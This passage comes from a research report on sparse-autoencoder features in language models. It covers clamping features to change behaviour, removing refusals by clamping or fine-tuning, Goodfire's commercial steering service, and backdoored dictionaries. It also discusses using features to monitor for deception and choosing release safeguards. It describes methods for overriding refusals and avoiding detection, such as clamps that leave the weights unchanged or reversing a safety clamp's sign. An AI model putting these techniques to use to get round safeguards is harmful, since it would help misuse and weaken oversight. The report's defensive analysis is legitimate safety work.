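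When the sentences were reworded, the features stayed active and could still be used to identify the recipient perfectly, but the effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. If a deception feature stays active on unfamiliar prompts, a developer could therefore more safely use it to detect deception than clamp it to change behavior. Detection and clamping need separate tests under new conditions.

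According to Munigety, removing a feature may have a large effect, no effect even though the feature tracks the concept well, or a small, specific effect because the model spreads the computation over many features. He expects the third outcome to be typical of large models, and the refusal features in Gemma 2 9B fit this pattern. His own evidence is narrow. It comes from an old model with 124 million parameters, one sentence template and a small dictionary trained on that template, and it involves no safety behavior.

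### Features or regions

The best argument for the optimistic position is that researchers can label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, then use the label to predict what clamping the feature will do. Labeling doesn't guarantee that the prediction will succeed. Predictions from careless labels often fail, but those from careful labels succeed, and clamping random features doesn't produce the same effects. A dense direction may control the model just as well but reveal little about what it represents. Templeton and colleagues, for example, couldn't interpret the dense vectors that worked. Similarly, a dense direction between the original and the misaligned GPT-4o might have changed the model's behavior as the toxic persona feature did, but the dictionary linked that feature to villains in fiction and to jailbreaks, and suggested why training on bad car advice could cause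 misalignment.

Skeptics can accept all of this and still deny that the individual feature is the cause. The model may use a multidimensional region of activation space, which a dictionary could divide in many ways. A feature, a mixture of features or a difference of averages would then change the behavior if it pushed activations into that region. This would explain why a dense mixture of refusal features did better than the features themselves, and why removing any one of them did almost nothing. It also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree about most features. On this view, clamping a feature gives good evidence about the region's causal role but little about that particular feature's.

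For refusal, the skeptical account fits the evidence better. The evidence is less clear for the toxic persona, where one feature had a much stronger effect than the rest, although OpenAI's later work found other features that also controlled misalignment. Repeating a clamping study with a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, would test the skeptical account. If both dictionaries contained a feature with the same label, and removing either one had the same effect, that would suggest the feature is a real part of the model. If the effect were spread over several features with other labels in the second dictionary, the region would be the better explanation. A same-layer comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B would take less work, and skeptics would find it hard to explain any advantage that remained.

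## Who can clamp features, and what that means for safeguards

Clamping a feature requires changing a model's activations while it runs, which users can't do through a chat window. The developer's staff can do it, and so can anyone who has downloaded the model's weights. At least one company has also sold access to models with adjustable features.

Anthropic announced in 2024 that clamping a feature had made Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam email, but added that its users can't manipulate its models this way. It also argued that people who hold a model's weights gain little from the method, because researchers had already demonstrated much simpler ways to remove safeguards. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports both claims, but neither claim covers customers of a service that lets them adjust features.

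### Ordinary users and the developer's staff

Users of a closed model can influence its features through what they write. Successful jailbreaks, for example, weaken refusal features. But users can't choose a feature, set its value or hold it there for a whole answer, so someone who wants a harmful answer still has to find a jailbreak.

Staff with access to the weights could already remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, or run an earlier version that never had refusal training. Clamping mainly makes such misuse harder to notice. It leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with an approved copy wouldn't reveal it. An employee could also turn a clamp on for one conversation and then off. A developer can't simply forbid clamping, because safety tests like Anthropic's depend on steering.

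### Clamping compared with fine-tuning

People with a model's weights can fine-tune it, edit it or steer it without permission. *TamperBench* (2026) tested a range of such attacks on 21 open models and looked for the most harmful result on each that largely preserved the model's abilities. It measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates how fully a model's answers carry out harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. The paper concludes that safety training fails when someone can modify a model's weights or internal representations.

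Fine-tuning can also severely reduce a model's abilities. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose and aimed only for harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model this impaired may agree to a harmful request but be unable to give useful help. Strong clamps can cause similar losses in ability.

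The studies of clamping and of fine-tuning used different models and measures, so they can't show which method preserves ability better on average. That matters little for the risk because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best one. If every model already has an effective attack that leaves its abilities mostly intact, clamping can add only a modest improvement. *Steering LLMs?* similarly acknowledges that steering could bring out dangerous abilities that an open model already has, but calls the added risk insignificant next to standard fine-tuning.

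### What a public dictionary saves

Free dictionaries now exist for several families of open models. Google DeepMind first released them for Gemma 2 in 2024. According to He and colleagues, Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Goodfire has released dictionaries for that model and for Llama 3.3 70B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides dictionaries for seven models, only one of which is a chat version. He and colleagues trained theirs on Qwen3 chat models because people mostly use the chat versions, which are also the ones developers train to refuse.

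The dictionaries took a lot of computation and storage to produce. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, using more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data.

But someone who wants to remove a safeguard doesn't need a whole suite. Lieberum and colleagues report that they could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's AI chips while training a dictionary of about 131,000 features. A dictionary of that size saw 8 billion vectors in training, which gives

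8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

or about a day. Collecting the activations costs extra, and storing them for one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. An experienced team could manage this, so a public dictionary saves it some time and money. For a beginner, the saving is much larger, since training a good dictionary is difficult and labeling the features takes further work.

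Websites further reduce the skill needed. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lets visitors search the labels and offers a steering tool, but it doesn't run every model it lists. After Alibaba released its dictionaries in May 2026, the site's page for Qwen3.5-27B showed the features but didn't let visitors run the model. Neuronpedia has also added Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B.

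A public dictionary makes it much easier to find and clamp a feature for a particular subject. It probably helps much less if someone only wants to remove refusals, because dense steering and fine-tuning can do that without a dictionary. Luo and colleagues found a large advantage for the dictionary on two models. If that advantage holds up in a same-layer comparison, public dictionaries would add more risk than they seem to now.

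### Selling access to features

Goodfire offered feature steering through its Ember service and listed the technology company Rakuten and the safety organization Apollo Research among the early users. Its November 2024 post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, promoted steering as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". Goodfire was selling the service, and light fine-tuning clearly outperformed steering with automatically labeled features on AxBench. The claim that steering takes little skill is more plausible, since customers only had to choose a feature and a strength. The post also advertised getting a model to engage in ways it had been unwilling to before, which a clamp does when it overrides a refusal.

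To limit harmful use, Goodfire removed features connected with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior, filtered what customers sent and received, and gave safety researchers access to the removed features only on request. It reported removing about 30 percent of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 percent from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Those figures include dead features, so they don't measure how many harmful features were removed.

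Removing features by label is a weak safeguard on its own. Many deception features remained available in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, unless the researchers who studied them had special access. When Berg and colleagues amplified some of these features along with role-play features, the model's answers were more toxic than when they suppressed them. A label may also not indicate a feature's effect on safety, as with the dialogue feature that made Claude claim to be a person. A filter on the model's answers might catch such effects, whichever feature caused them.

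Removing features also makes defense harder. A feature that activates on scams could help a model write one, but it could also help a company detect them. Goodfire gives researchers access to removed features on request, which keeps that defensive use possible.

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated both the demo and the programming interface. The dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is still publicly available to download. On the download page, Goodfire recommends it for interpretability and steering and requires users to accept Meta's license for the model. People who run the downloaded dictionary aren't subject to the filters that Goodfire had applied to its customers' requests.

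Ember ran open models, so its customers could have downloaded the weights and changed them without Goodfire's help. Customers of a similar service for a closed model would have no other access to the model's internals, so Anthropic's argument about simpler methods would not apply to them. Clamping would give them a new way around refusals, and the service would need strict limits from the start.

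### What researchers withhold

Researchers disagree about whether feature dictionaries need safeguards. Goodfire wrote that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risk. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that its dictionaries pose no meaningful risk of misuse and therefore describes no safeguards. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope under a license that allows nearly any use.

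Others are more cautious. Khan and colleagues, who looked for features that increase refusal, plan to publish their code only after a safety review. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that makes a model safer can make it less safe when applied with the opposite sign, and recommends adding safeguards that check a system's output. *Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. It forbids using its tools to generate harmful material or, outside scientific research, to interfere with a model's abilities. Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses permission to use the tools. Qwen's developer then has legal grounds to act, but it can't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

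Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compares the risk with. A dictionary adds little risk compared with fine-tuning an open model, but a lot compared with having no method at all, since it shows a beginner which features to change. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) argues that whatever lets a well-meaning operator steer an open model toward safer behavior usually lets a malicious one steer it toward harmful behavior. If open models become far more capable and remain this easy to steer, human misuse could become a greater danger than models that nobody can control. This concern is mainly about releasing weights, and withholding dictionaries would do little to address it, since steering also works without them.

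### Features as monitors and training tools

Anthropic suggested in 2024 that features could help monitor models for dangerous behavior such as deceiving a user, and it has since used them to flag transcripts during training. *Qwen-Scope* uses features to classify toxic text in several languages. Monitoring is safer than clamping in one respect, because it reads the activations without changing them and so can't damage the model's abilities. However, a false alarm may interrupt a legitimate user, and a missed detection may let harm through.

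A developer can also clamp a feature to produce bad behavior and then train the model to avoid it. The Qwen team tried this on endless repetition, which is too rare in ordinary training for the model to learn much from it. The model wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and the researchers steered one of them toward repetition so that training would penalize it. Repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training in all three models. Scores on other tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

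The researchers first tried to steer the model toward better answers. That didn't work well, because steering alone couldn't produce correct reasoning over many steps and sometimes made the text less fluent. They concluded that bad behavior is easier to induce than good behavior. They didn't test whether this also holds for harmful behavior, but if it does, clamping will favor attackers over defenders with the same access.

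### Protecting a clamp that serves as a safeguard

If a developer clamps a refusal feature to a high value in all conversations, the safeguard consists of a direction, a value and a few lines of code. Anyone who can edit these can turn the safeguard off, and reversing the sign of the value might make the model less safe than it was without the clamp. Publishing an open model with such a clamp also gives every user a labeled direction for refusal. A clamp can therefore protect a hosted model, but it offers almost no protection against people who run the model themselves.

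Dictionaries need protection too, because tampering with one can change the behavior of an otherwise untouched model. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* and argue that developers should treat dictionaries as security-sensitive. Developers can check that a downloaded file matches the publisher's original and test the whole system's behavior, not only the dictionary's accuracy.

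How developers apply the clamp determines how much of the dictionary they need to check. If they add back the error term, the clamp moves the activation only along the clamped feature's direction. Altering the dictionary's other directions then has no effect, so they need to check only that feature's encoder and direction. If they discard the error term and pass on the reconstruction, any part of the dictionary can affect the model. They can further reduce the risk from an altered dictionary by using it only to choose a direction, as Assogba and colleagues did, and leaving it out of the running system.

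A monitor for a clamped feature has to record the natural activation before the clamp replaces it. A sudden fall in the refusal feature's natural activation across many conversations could be a sign of a new jailbreak, even while the clamp keeps the feature active.

### Access rules, logs and release decisions

The evidence is clearest about releasing weights. Developers can't rely on refusal training once the weights are public, so they should judge an open model by what it can do without refusals. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that releasing weights is irreversible and calls for rigorous risk assessment. Google also filtered harmful material from the model's pretraining data, which can help even against clamping because clamping can only bring out what a model has learned. Google ran a reduced set of tests on Gemma 3, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often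 provide enough assurance about a weaker one. That reasoning is sound for open models only if the tests of the stronger model measured its abilities and didn't count refusals as evidence of safety.

Once an ordinary open model's weights are public, withholding a dictionary for it protects little and makes safety research harder. Lieberum and colleagues released their dictionaries partly because the cost of training them had limited research outside industry. The case for review is stronger when a dictionary accompanies a much more capable model, or when a publication lists the exact features and settings that remove a safeguard. Other researchers can usually assess the risk from a description of the result and its size.

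For hosted models, the evidence favors checking the model's answers and limiting which features customers can adjust and by how much. No experiment discussed here tests how well logging prevents misuse, so the case for logging rests on how clamping works. A clamp leaves no trace in the weights, so a useful log would record who applied it, to which feature, at what value and for which conversations. Staff who can turn off a safety clamp should not also be able to edit the log.
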